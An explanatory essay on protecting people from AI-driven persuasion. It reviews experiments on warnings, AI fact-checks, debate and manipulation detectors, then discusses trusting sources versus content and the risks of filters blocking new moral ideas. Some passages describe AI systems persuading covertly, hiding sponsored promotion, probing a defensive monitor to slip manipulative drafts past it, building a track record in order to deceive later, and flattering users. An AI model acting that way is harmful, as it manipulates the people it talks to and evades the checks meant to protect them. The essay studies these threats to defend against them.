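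A much vaguer warning may work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by about 48 percent. Telling people which side the AI would take gave no significant extra protection. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, so a loss of trust doesn't seem to explain their effect.

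This is an impressive result for a few sentences of text, and it makes the more elaborate defenses look less remarkable. Part of the effect of a warden or highlighter may come from reminding people that the AI could have an agenda, but a reminder doesn't help them tell which arguments deserve less weight. These political experiments had no right answers to compare people's opinions with, so some of the persuasion that the warnings prevented may have been justified. Orchinik and Rand recommend testing whether such warnings also weaken useful persuasion.

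Warnings have been much less effective for purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book, most of them with a chatbot's help. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". When the chatbot actively promoted these, 61.2 percent of people chose one. When people also got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5 percent did, but the reduction wasn't significant.

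One reason may be that people lost little by taking the chatbot's suggestion. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so on average these books were as good as the others. Most people who had kept their book instead of taking a $1 bonus stood by their choice after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. But this can't explain the fund experiment, in which one fund was always worse and disclosing the bank's interest still made no difference.

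The difference may be whether people have an earlier opinion to return to. Someone who hears that a chatbot is pushing a policy can return to her previous view, while a shopper who hears that a product is sponsored still doesn't know which product is better. If so, a warning about motives will protect existing views better than it will help people form new ones. The woman has begun to doubt her old view and doesn't yet have a new one, so her situation may be closer to the shopper's.

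### Fact-checks from an AI

In an early experiment, AI fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, even though the AI correctly identified 90 percent of the false ones. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 2,159 Americans on 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. Fact-checks by humans improved people's discernment by 18 points.

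Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when the AI wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it was unsure about them. People may have taken "I can't confirm this" as a sign that the story could well be true.

The human fact-checks helped mainly by making people more willing to believe true stories, and had little effect on belief in false ones. ChatGPT 3.5 could confirm only 3 of the 20 true headlines. A current model with web access could confirm many more, so the experiment is only weak evidence against AI fact-checking today. But it suggests that a defensive AI should also tell people when a claim is true. The warden is instructed to stay silent when it sees no problem, so it never confirms true claims. If the woman's adviser never confirmed anything, she might doubt the honest farmers in the forum as much as the invented ones.

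### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

A person can also hear AIs argue opposite sides of a question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on unfamiliar questions about science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three rounds, using at most 100 words each time. The experiments involved a total of 507 people across several formats.

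Among people who judged a debate alone, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among those who instead questioned a single AI, which defended the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others, the share did not really change (51.3 to 48.8 percent). A lone advocate can persuade people without helping them find the right answer, and an opponent seems to help them tell which side is right.

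However, the 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The people who judged debates alone started below 50 percent accuracy, the rate expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Even if the debate had only led them to switch answers at random, their accuracy would have risen toward 50 percent. Two other groups, which started near 50 percent, gained 11 and 4 points from reading debates, but neither gain was statistically significant.

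Pooling people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent after the debate. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. So, at least on factual questions, the woman might learn more by asking several thoughtful friends for their separate judgments of a debate than by talking it over with them.

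A person might let her AI adviser read the debate and report who won. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. These judges were less capable than the debaters, just as a cheap adviser might be less capable than an expensive attacker.

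Earlier debate experiments, which Carro and colleagues review, found clearer benefits when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate may therefore help the woman more with facts she lacks, such as how farms house their hens, than with deciding how much the hens' suffering matters once she knows the facts.

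### Short tasks and unprepared attackers

Many of these experiments used decisions with a known right answer, such as choosing the fund with the best expected return. This makes a defense easy to score but also makes defending easier, because the defensive AI can often work out the answer itself. The political experiments had no right answer, so researchers could measure only how far people's views moved. None of the experiments compared people's final views with those they would have reached after long, undisturbed thought, so they can't show whether a defensive AI brings people closer to their considered values.

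The tests were also brief. The conversations with wardens lasted 9 to 11 turns, and Smith and colleagues' whole study took half an hour. People tend to stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, so a defense that worked in one session might become less effective over months of use. But users might also learn which warnings to trust, which would make the defense more useful over time. No one has yet tested which effect is stronger.

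Most importantly, the attackers had no training against the defenses. In the warden experiment, the attacking AI's instructions didn't mention a warden. Smith and colleagues told their chatbot to back off when users resisted and to use each tactic at most three times, limits that a determined attacker wouldn't set. In the simulations by Pi and colleagues, malicious assistants that planned a strategy before replying got lower manipulation scores from the detectors and persuaded simulated users more often than those that didn't.

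A real attacker could go beyond planning and test its messages before posting them. The warden was an ordinary commercial model with public instructions, so the trade body could run its own copy and check each draft against it. Suppose the copy flagged 70 percent of manipulative drafts, and each result was independent of the others. With 12 drafts, the trade body would have a 98.6 percent chance of getting at least one through. In practice, the results would be related, because a warden that flags one version of an argument will often flag the next, so the trade body would probably need more drafts for the same chance.

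Attackers may lose some influence when they try to avoid detection. In one condition of the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its persuasion. People then identified fewer of the sponsored books, but only 40.7 percent chose one, down from 61.2 percent. Since about 20 percent would have chosen a sponsored book by chance, concealment cut the chatbot's influence by about half. A defense that attackers have learned to evade could therefore still protect people somewhat, by forcing the attackers to use weaker messages. How much it protects them would depend on whether an attacker trained for the purpose could learn to be both subtle and persuasive.

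## Should arguments be judged by their source or by their content?

An adviser that can't tell whether a message is manipulative can still consider who sent it, as people do when they trust a doctor's opinion about a rash more than a stranger's. It is less obvious that the woman should treat arguments about meat this way, since a good argument is no worse for coming from a trade body. But AI persuasion makes the source matter more, because anyone can learn less from finding an argument convincing when it has been skillfully optimized to persuade.

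### What a convincing argument is worth

Suppose the woman reads a post arguing that hens are better off in crowded barns than outdoors. She had given this a 1 percent chance of being true, but she finds the argument convincing. How much she should change her mind depends on how often she would meet an argument this convincing if the claim were true, compared with how often she would if it were false.

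Among 10,000 theses that each have a 1 percent chance of being true, about 100 are true and 9,900 are false. If ordinary speakers can find a convincing argument for 50 percent of the true theses and 5 percent of the false ones, they will have convincing arguments for about 50 true theses and 495 false ones. A thesis they argue for convincingly therefore has a 50 in 545 chance of being true, or about 9 percent. An AI optimized for persuasion might find convincing arguments for 95 percent of the true theses and 90 percent of the false ones, which is 95 true theses and 8,910 false ones. A convincing argument from that AI should therefore leave a listener's belief in the thesis at about 1 percent.

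| Who wrote the argument | Finds one if the thesis is true | Finds one if it is false | Her belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary speaker | 50% | 5% | 9.2% |
| An optimizer | 95% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Unknown, with a one in ten chance of an optimizer | 54.5% | 13.5% | 3.9% |

The post could be word for word the same in all three cases. The last row shows how optimizers reduce the effect that everyone else's arguments should have. Even if nine in ten writers are ordinary people, a reader who can't tell them from optimizers should give a convincing argument only about a third of the effect it would otherwise deserve.

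These figures are invented, but the experiments support the same conclusion. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and questioning a single AI advocate didn't help people find the right answer.

### Refusing to be moved

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes how, as a young man, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He went on to read other eccentric historians. Several were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believe.

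Alexander calls this habit "epistemic learned helplessness". Someone who has it may admit that an argument makes complete sense and still refuse to change their mind. He defends it with the same reasoning as in the optimizer example. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks most people would be wrong to trust theirs, because almost anyone could argue them into anything.

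Reading rival theories also gave him a rough measure of his gullibility. If five incompatible theories all seem proven, at most one of them is true, so at least four in five arguments that feel this strong support something false. The woman could deliberately run the same test by asking her adviser to make the best case for each of several incompatible views about what people owe to hens. If every case convinces her, she should give little weight to feeling convinced by the next one.

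Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, quotes the blogger Benquo's related suggestion that most people may already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is a security vulnerability. If so, it makes sense for them to ignore clever arguments and judge whether the speaker seems friendly, relying on signs of group membership that are hard to fake. That may have worked well against human swindlers, but it works badly against the trade body's system, which has been friendly for three months and can pick up a group's vocabulary in seconds.

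Refusing to be persuaded also favors whatever people believed first, which may be wrong. Alexander notes that in some circles the idea that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. The woman grew up eating meat, so if she learned to ignore every argument she couldn't refute, she would probably keep eating it, as the trade body wanted.

### The case for trusting sources

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, and suspected that he could never follow the mathematics behind relativity, however long he studied. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he considers absurd. He concludes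 that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Asking one expert about another doesn't make a person independent, since it only extends the chain of people she relies on.

Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there can be evidence. There can be evidence about whether trimming a hen's beak causes lasting pain, so the woman would be foolish to trust her own guess over a veterinary scientist's. But there may be no such thing as evidence about how much that pain matters. If nobody has better evidence about that than she does, she has no expert to defer to.

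In practice, people judge arguments by both their source and their content. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) proposes that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. It compares these to the way people walk through a crowd, trusting others not to collide with them while keeping half an eye on where everyone is going. Listeners judge a source by whether the speaker is competent and means well, which can depend on the topic and the speaker's interests. For example, a listener might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Listeners judge content by whether it fits what they already believe. If a trusted speaker contradicts a firm belief, the listener has to trust the speaker less or hold the belief less firmly.

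*How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) makes the bolder claim that such mechanisms leave people largely immune to mass persuasion. People reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. Most effects in the 2026 policy experiments faded, which fits this claim quite well, but the large initial shift shows that the protection is incomplete. Participants had no particular reason to trust the AI, so its many factual claims probably persuaded them by seeming like good arguments.

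### Choosing between experts

Anyone who relies on experts has to choose between them when they disagree. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose without becoming an expert. An AI attacker could interfere with all five.

| Evidence about an expert | How an AI attacker could interfere |
|---|---|
| The expert's arguments and replies to rivals | Answer every objection quickly and fluently |
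| Agreement from other experts | Post the same opinion from many accounts |
| Credentials and appraisals by other experts | Invent them, or quote real experts selectively |
| Interests and biases | Hide who is paying |
| Past track record | Stay accurate until a falsehood is worth more |

A novice who can't judge two experts' claims may still notice that one answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman considers this a reasonable sign of expertise, but he is wary of quick, smooth replies, because coaching can produce them. AI systems now produce such replies without any coaching, so speed and polish are very weak evidence of expertise. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber similarly argues in PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument* that a speaker can use an argument to impress or intimidate an audience that can't properly assess it.

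A source's interests are often easier to discover, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing who paid would let a reader discount a favorable conclusion without finding any error in the study. But people don't always use this information well, as the bank fund experiment showed.

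Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has for judging experts. A novice can sometimes check an expert's answers, because some questions that only experts can answer today will be easy for anyone later. Few people now could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day could tell. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something that other people don't.

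Most moral questions are never settled by later events, as many factual questions are. People can use a track record to decide whom to trust about conditions in barns, but someone who is always right about those conditions may have no special insight into what we owe hens.

### The case for content

An argument's source doesn't determine whether it is valid, and someone with no reputation may have a true idea. The trade body could be right about barns, and the woman could miss useful evidence if her adviser discarded its material unread. Trusted sources can also all be wrong at once. Goldman warns that biases can affect a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, and leave a novice with no unbiased expert for comparison.

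A law student commenting on Alexander's essay gave an example about values, the 1927 case *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld a law allowing compulsory sterilization. The student had found that nearly everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for the law. Pierce Butler, the only dissenter, gave no reasons, and the student considered him wrong about almost everything else. Someone at the time who followed either the most respected sources or the best-sounding arguments would have approved of compulsory sterilization.

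Correcting an error like that takes people willing to follow an unpopular argument. Alexander concedes that people who never learn his kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or believers in quack medicine. But he thinks only they can discover that something basic is wrong and make others willing to consider it.

People may judge arguments better in groups than alone. Sperber and colleagues argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate other people's arguments, which would explain why they look so hard for reasons on their own side. This can work well in a group because each member argues for one view and scrutinizes the others, so nobody has to research every side alone. But it works only if the members disagree and sincerely want the right answer. In the forum, the trade body's system provides disagreement but has no sincere interest in the right answer.

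Christiano prefers to look at a message's effects rather than model its speaker, which puts him on the side of judging by content. Dai's filter for unnatural messages, by contrast, would make honest people look suspicious when they changed their minds. But Christiano still relies on the source, because his theorem protects only a defender that knows it is facing an attacker, and his proposals for deposits and legal liability require identifying the sender.

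### Earning trust in order to spend it

An attacker that knows people rely on track records can build a good one. Suppose the woman thinks a new acquaintance may be honest and careful, honest but careless, or a patient attacker who will tell the truth until it matters. Over a few weeks the acquaintance makes 20 claims that she can check, and all are right. If careless people get 80 percent of such claims right, they would get all 20 right only about 1 percent of the time, so she can nearly rule out carelessness. But the record doesn't help her tell an honest, careful person from an attacker, because either would have been right all 20 times.

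Among people who deal with one another continually, concern for reputation limits this kind of betrayal. Sperber and colleagues point out that misleading someone for an immediate advantage can damage a reputation, and that the damage can outweigh the gain. This deterrent depends on reputations being slow to build and hard to replace. A person has time for only a few false friendships, but the trade body can run thousands of helpful accounts at once and can do without any one of them. It gains from sacrificing an account whenever the deception is worth more than the cost of a replacement.

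One defense is to make sources lose more if they deceive someone, through Christiano's deposits and legal liability or through a verified identity that can't easily be replaced. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* suggests matching the amount of confirmation to the stakes. Someone's word may be enough for a casual question, while a more important question may call for a staked reputation for honesty or a cryptographic guarantee. The woman could apply this by never relying on a source for more than it would lose by deceiving her. An anonymous friend who has been right about 20 recipes has earned her trust about the next recipe, but not about a large donation.

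Sperber and colleagues note that judging a speaker's trustworthiness separately for each topic and circumstance takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression instead. The trade body's system can therefore earn people's trust with accurate nutrition advice and then use that trust to influence their views on the ethics of farming.

Using her trust to influence her values is also safer for the attacker. If the system lies about an audit, someone may find the audit and expose the lie. If it gently recommends that she stop feeling guilty, no later event will prove it wrong, so she will still trust it the next evening and it can use that trust again.

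### Speaking through a trusted friend

The trade body could also persuade a friend the woman trusts instead of approaching her directly. The friend would then repeat the argument sincerely, with no hidden motive for her to discover. A digital signature could prove that the message came from her friend, but it wouldn't show how the friend came to believe it.

Goldman's analysis of agreement among experts shows why a second opinion adds no evidence if it only repeats the first. Suppose a woman thinks a factual claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of two friends is four times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. If one friend believes it, she should think it 80 percent likely. If both believe it and formed their opinions independently, the figure rises to 94 percent. If the second friend only repeats what the first one says, it stays at 80 percent.

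A second friend who repeats only 40 percent of what the first tells him also adds no evidence if he is just as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one. His agreement counts as further evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true. That might be because he looked into it separately, or because he examined the first friend's reasons and would have noticed a mistake.

If the trade body's system talked the first friend into the claim, and the friend didn't check it, even the first opinion is worth only as much as the system's original argument, which by the earlier figures could be almost nothing. So the woman should ask her friends how they came to their views, as well as what they think. Asking is easy over dinner but nearly impossible in a forum with thousands of members. Sperber and colleagues suspect that people may notice shared origins when they are obvious in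 face-to-face conversation but overlook them in beliefs that spread through a whole population. They add that reputations often spread the same way, accepted mainly because others accept them.

### Tracking reliability and origins

AI could do some of this checking. Forethought's design for "reliability tracking" collects a public figure's past statements, takes a sample, and sorts it into factual claims, predictions and promises. It then checks the claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. Users see a separate rating for each type of statement, perhaps with a note that someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another. Forethought prefers this to a single general reputation, which is easier to game. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

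People would try to game these ratings too. They could make vague claims, say only safe and boring things, or delete predictions that turned out badly. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible meanings of a vague claim and tracking who says interesting things and who deletes old predictions. Even then, the ratings would not expose an attacker who stays accurate until the decisive moment. But they would give new accounts no credit, so the attacker would first have to supply a lot of accurate information.

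"Provenance tracing" describes a system that tracks claims instead of people. It breaks a document into single claims, follows each one back through its citations, and estimates the reliability of every link. It also looks for sources that cite one another in a circle and adjusts for known conflicts of interest. If 20 forum posts all rested on one audit paid for by a trade body, a reader would see one source instead of 20. An AI's unsourced statement would count as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make their systems show where claims come from.

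Tracing has weaknesses too. Forethought warns that errors could accumulate when one AI judgment builds on another. If each step were right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all ten steps in a chain would be right only about 60 percent of the time. There is also little to trace when the trade body's system persuades her friend in a private conversation and he passes the idea on as his own.

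### Combining source and content

One compromise is for readers to use the source to choose what to read, then judge what it says without regard to who wrote it. They have to choose somehow, since nobody can read everything that AI systems write. Christiano expected that in a world with so much AI writing, he would ignore random messages from strangers, much as people ignore spam now.

Forgetting the author goes too far, because she would also forget that the trade body may have hand-picked its farmers' stories. The source also matters whenever a claim rests on someone's say-so. It works better to divide an argument into steps and ask what each one depends on. Suppose someone in the forum argues as follows:

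| Step | What it depends on | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Hens in the new barns have low levels of stress hormones | Measurements | Check the data and who selected them |
| My neighbor's hens seem content | Someone's word | Give it as much weight as the speaker has earned |
| Killing an animal painlessly does it no wrong if it has lived well | A moral judgment | Think about it, and look for counterexamples |
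| So it is not wrong to kill these hens for food | Logic | Check whether it follows from the other steps |

A reader can check the last step without trusting anyone. As Sperber and colleagues observe, a logical proof is believable even when it comes from an untrustworthy source. If someone states the premises precisely enough, a computer can check whether the conclusion follows. Here it doesn't, because the argument has no premise that these hens die painlessly, and low stress hormones and a neighbor's impression don't establish that they have lived well. The check would expose the missing premises however well the author had hidden their absence.

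Checking an argument can also restore the evidential value it loses when its author optimizes it to persuade. The AI in the earlier example finds a convincing argument for 95 percent of true theses and 90 percent of false ones. Suppose the woman counts only arguments that pass a strict test, and the AI can find one for 95 percent of true theses but only 1 percent of false ones. An argument that passes should raise her belief in a thesis from 1 percent to 49 percent, even though the same AI wrote it for the same purpose. She can ignore the author's skill to the extent that the test screens out arguments for false theses.

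An attacker would look for whatever the test misses. Someone has to translate the argument from ordinary English into precise terms, and a translation that uses "lived well" in two senses could let a bad argument pass. The woman also has to trust the translator, often her adviser. And no computer can determine whether a painless death wrongs an animal that has lived well. A trade body facing a good checker would focus on that premise, though she would at least know it was the one she needed to think about.

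## Would a defensive filter also block valuable new ideas?

The woman's adviser can check a statistic or a step of logic, but it has no reliable way to test a new moral premise. It might instead check whether the premise is something its author would normally say. Dai described a filter that works this way in his exchange with Christiano, and argued that it could make moral progress depend on the filter's predictions.

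### A filter that learns what people normally say

Dai imagined that Christiano's AI would keep a statistical model of the range of things an uncompromised Dai might say. It would flag any message outside or near the edge of that range as possible evidence that an AI-powered attack had persuaded Dai and was using him to reach Christiano. Such a filter wouldn't need to understand the argument. It might even catch a trusted friend who sincerely repeats an attacker's message, because the message would differ from what the friend normally says.

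Suppose a hen farmer has defended his trade in the woman's forum for six years. After a bad winter and a lot of thought, he concludes that he has been wronging his birds, and he wants to say so. Dai's reasoning then goes as follows:

1. People change their minds without any attacker's help, so the filter has to predict how the farmer's views would naturally develop. It didn't predict this change.
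2. Before the farmer posts, his own AI warns him that other members' AIs will become more suspicious of him and may block him, now or later.
3. He posts something milder, or nothing. Other people with unexpected opinions do the same.
4. Opinion in the forum now develops along the lines the filters expected. What the filters let through shapes moral progress more than what people actually work out for themselves.
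5. Someone notices this and proposes to improve the filters. An attacker would also want to change them, so nobody can tell whether the proposal is honest, and the early mistakes may become permanent.

The farmer's silence deprives the woman of some of the best evidence she could get. Suppose farmers defend their trade 99 percent of the time if it is morally acceptable and 90 percent of the time if it isn't. If she starts out 50 percent confident that farming is acceptable, hearing one more farmer defend it raises her confidence to only 52 percent, while hearing a farmer say he has changed his mind lowers it to 9 percent. The second message is informative partly because it is rare, which is also why the filter flags it.

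The fourth step could also reinforce itself, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose members' opinions follow a bell curve, the filter flags the most extreme 5 percent, and those people stop posting. The remaining posts span a narrower range of opinion, so if the filter is updated to treat that range as normal, its limits tighten. If the limits are always set at 1.96 standard deviations from the average, the filter will flag about 9 percent of members after one update, 11 percent after two, and eventually about 18 percent.

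Christiano's approach, which judges a message by its effects, should let a surprising but sound argument through. But he conceded that it would look a lot like Dai's filter when people have to work out together what is right despite saboteurs. An honest person with a new idea could then be mistaken for a saboteur.

### How a low error rate can hide the loss

A filter could block most of the important new ideas and still look accurate. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 messages include 500 manipulative ones and 10 that carry a transformative moral idea.

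| Kind of message | Number | Share blocked | Number blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Transformative | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Everything else | 9,490 | 5% | about 475 |

The filter wrongly blocks about 480 of the 9,500 harmless messages, including six of the ten transformative ideas. Its makers can truthfully report a false-positive rate of about 5 percent, but losing those ideas barely affects that rate. It would be 5.0 percent if the filter blocked none of the ten and 5.1 percent if it blocked all of them.

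Spot checks wouldn't help much either. An auditor who examined 200 harmless messages at random would have only a 19 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. The average error rate also counts every message as equally valuable. If a transformative idea is worth 1,000 ordinary messages, the filter removes a third of the total value of the harmless messages, even though its reported error rate is 5 percent.

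No experiment has measured how often a filter blocks new moral ideas. Wachowiak and colleagues measured their warden's false positives on ordinary advice about matters such as funds and job candidates. The rate would probably be higher for new ideas if the filter flags whatever is unusual. The 90 percent figure for manipulative messages may also be too high. Dai assumed that the attacker would tell its AI to avoid looking suspicious, whereas the farmer is just saying what he thinks. If the trade body learned to sound ordinary and the filter caught only 30 percent of its messages, the filter could still block the same six ideas.

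### Moral ideas that officials treated as dangerous

In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed pamphlets to prominent people in the southern United States. A Library of Congress print, *New method of assorting the mail*, shows a mob raiding the post office in Charleston, South Carolina, that July and burning the abolitionist mail. The city's postmaster refused to deliver such pamphlets. According to *Amos Kendall*, a biography by the US Postal Service's historian, Postmaster General Kendall admitted he had no legal authority to exclude them from the mail but supported the postmaster anyway.

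Kendall's report to Congress, reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *The Post-Office Controversy*, reads much like a complaint about manipulation. He objected that an organized group had raised a large sum, that its accounts of slavery were exaggerated and sometimes false, and that its pictures were "calculated to operate on the passions" and would cause murder and rebellion. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban such mailings. Congress didn't agree on a clear rule, but many later postmasters general read a vague 1836 law as forbidding delivery wherever a state had banned antislavery literature. The House of Representatives also refused to consider petitions against slavery. Its 1837 resolution, reproduced in the National Archives' *The "Gag Rule" Resolution*, set them aside without debate or even a reading, and the House didn't rescind the rule until 1844.

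A modern highlighter might have flagged the features of the pamphlets that Kendall disliked. Dai's filter, if it had learned from what white southerners normally said, would also have flagged the pamphlets' central claim, that slavery was wrong and should end immediately. Some of the pamphlets may have contained exaggerations, but that claim was right.

In other cases an author withholds an idea before anyone can block it. Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote the first known argument in England that the law should stop punishing sex between men, for which the penalty was hanging. The essay remained unpublished until 1978. He later wrote a broader defense of sexual liberty. Schofield (2014), who directs the research project that edits Bentham's works, explains that Bentham didn't dare publish this later work because he thought it would ruin his reputation. Like the farmer,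 Bentham predicted the reaction and stayed silent, so a count of blocked messages would not have included his arguments.

These cases show that people can mistake moral progress for a threat, but not how often this happens, because people remember the suppressed ideas that later won acceptance and forget most of the others. New moral ideas can also be terrible. Respectable people once supported compulsory sterilization as a reform, and a filter that stopped the idea from spreading would have done a lot of good.

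### Mill's argument from fallibility

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against suppressing opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute, yet every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed they would destroy society. Mill thought him the gentlest of rulers and as capable as anyone of appreciating Christianity.

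Mill considered the objection that governments raise taxes and fight wars on the basis of fallible judgments, so they should also be able to suppress ideas that seem harmful. He answered that we can reasonably act on an opinion if people have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed. Taking away those opportunities also takes away the reason for confidence. This applies even to an AI adviser far more capable than any human. If it blocks the arguments that might show its moral views to be wrong, the lack of good objections is no evidence that those views are right.

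John Stuart Mill thought that persecution sometimes defeats truth. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least 20 times before Martin Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought the advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until one attempt comes at a favorable moment.

A filter could weaken that advantage. If it blocks an idea 60 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, it will block five attempts in a row only 8 percent of the time. But if it blocks the idea for the same reason every time, the fifth attempt will do no better than the first. Human censors die, lose power and disagree with one another, but an AI filter could repeat the same mistake for as long as people use it.

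Mill's argument doesn't fully settle the case of the woman's adviser. He condemned deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, and she silences nobody by choosing a filter for herself. But he also thought that social disapproval could suppress opinions as effectively as the law, and many private filters might do the same unintentionally.

A bigger difficulty is the number of objections. Mill wanted to leave a standing invitation to the whole world to prove our beliefs wrong, and in 1859 accepting it took someone's effort. The trade body's system can now produce thousands of objections a day, more than the woman can read. Something has to choose among them, and Mill's argument is more useful for judging whether that choice is open to correction than for deciding how to make it.

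### Missing voices and discredited voices

How a filter handles messages it flags as untrustworthy affects how easily its users can recover from its mistakes. C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two ways a community can shut out other views. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, while an echo chamber teaches its members to distrust outsiders. Hearing a missing argument can pop a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members already have a reason to dismiss the argument.

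The woman's filter puts her in a bubble if it silently drops the farmer's post, and starts to build an echo chamber if it labels him as possibly compromised. Nguyen gives the example of a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts control everyone outside the cult and will deny their own existence, so every denial seems to prove the leader right. "An AI attack has compromised him" could work the same way, since she would expect a compromised person to protest.

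AI attacks are real, unlike the ghosts, and Nguyen accepts that deep distrust of outsiders is sometimes appropriate, as it was for opponents of the Nazis in Germany. But someone inside an echo chamber is unlikely to detect it, because she judges every source by beliefs she acquired there.

Nguyen also describes how echo chambers use conspiracy theories to make independent witnesses seem to be repeating a single source. If 40 farmers separately changed their minds after the same bad winter, Dai's filter would classify their 40 unlikely messages with the same conclusion as a coordinated campaign. Genuine moral movements may often look coordinated, since their members learn from one another and some, like the abolitionists, organize and raise money.

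A filter can also make agreement look more meaningful than it is. Nguyen points out that if someone picks friends for their belief in the Paleo diet, the friends' agreement about the diet should count for little. Agreement among forum members should also count for little if the filter let them through because their views matched the ones it was set to accept.

### Telling progress from corruption

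To avoid these mistakes, a filter would need to distinguish moral progress from harmful value drift, a change in values that people wouldn't endorse under good conditions for reflection. Requiring the approval of people's earlier selves would block some moral progress, because many slaveholders would have been horrified to learn that they would one day oppose slavery. Approval from their later selves isn't enough either, because a successfully manipulated person may approve of the result.

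Another approach is to look for agreement between independent reasoners. One commenter suggested to Dai that researchers could build several models of good philosophical reasoning and check them against one another and against people protected from outside influence. Dai thought this risky because all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test. A Forethought interview with the blogger Matthew Adelstein raises the related danger that people could lock in mediocre values by rejecting whatever moral conclusions strike them as weird.

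A more practical standard is a process of changing minds that many people already consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

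Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls between 2019 and 2023, on topics such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three-quarters discussed a group of the proposals, while the rest talked about travel as a control group. The researchers told participants to treat the AI as a discussion partner and didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone.

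On average, people who discussed the proposals tended to change their views in the same direction as participants in the original polls. This relationship was statistically significant for both the general political questions and those about chatbots, but didn't appear in the control group. The six models had very similar effects. The polls had brought the average Democrat and Republican 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, but the AI conversations did not bring them closer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear.

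This is reassuring about how ordinary chatbots influence people, and the same test could reveal a model that pushes them in an unusual direction. But the test can't show whether a particular message is manipulative, since an attacker could use flattery to shift opinions in the same direction as a poll did. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes in opinion don't prove that similar reasoning produced them.

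The standard is weakest for new ideas. Someone had to write each of the 65 proposals before anyone could deliberate about it, so the benchmark has no entry for a duty to hens that the farmer has only just thought of. Familiar questions can also become outdated. Hewitt and colleagues left out issues such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They also warn that an AI might rightly move people in the opposite direction from a poll, for instance by giving them better information. They recommend investigating large differences case by case and don't propose the benchmark as a target for training models.

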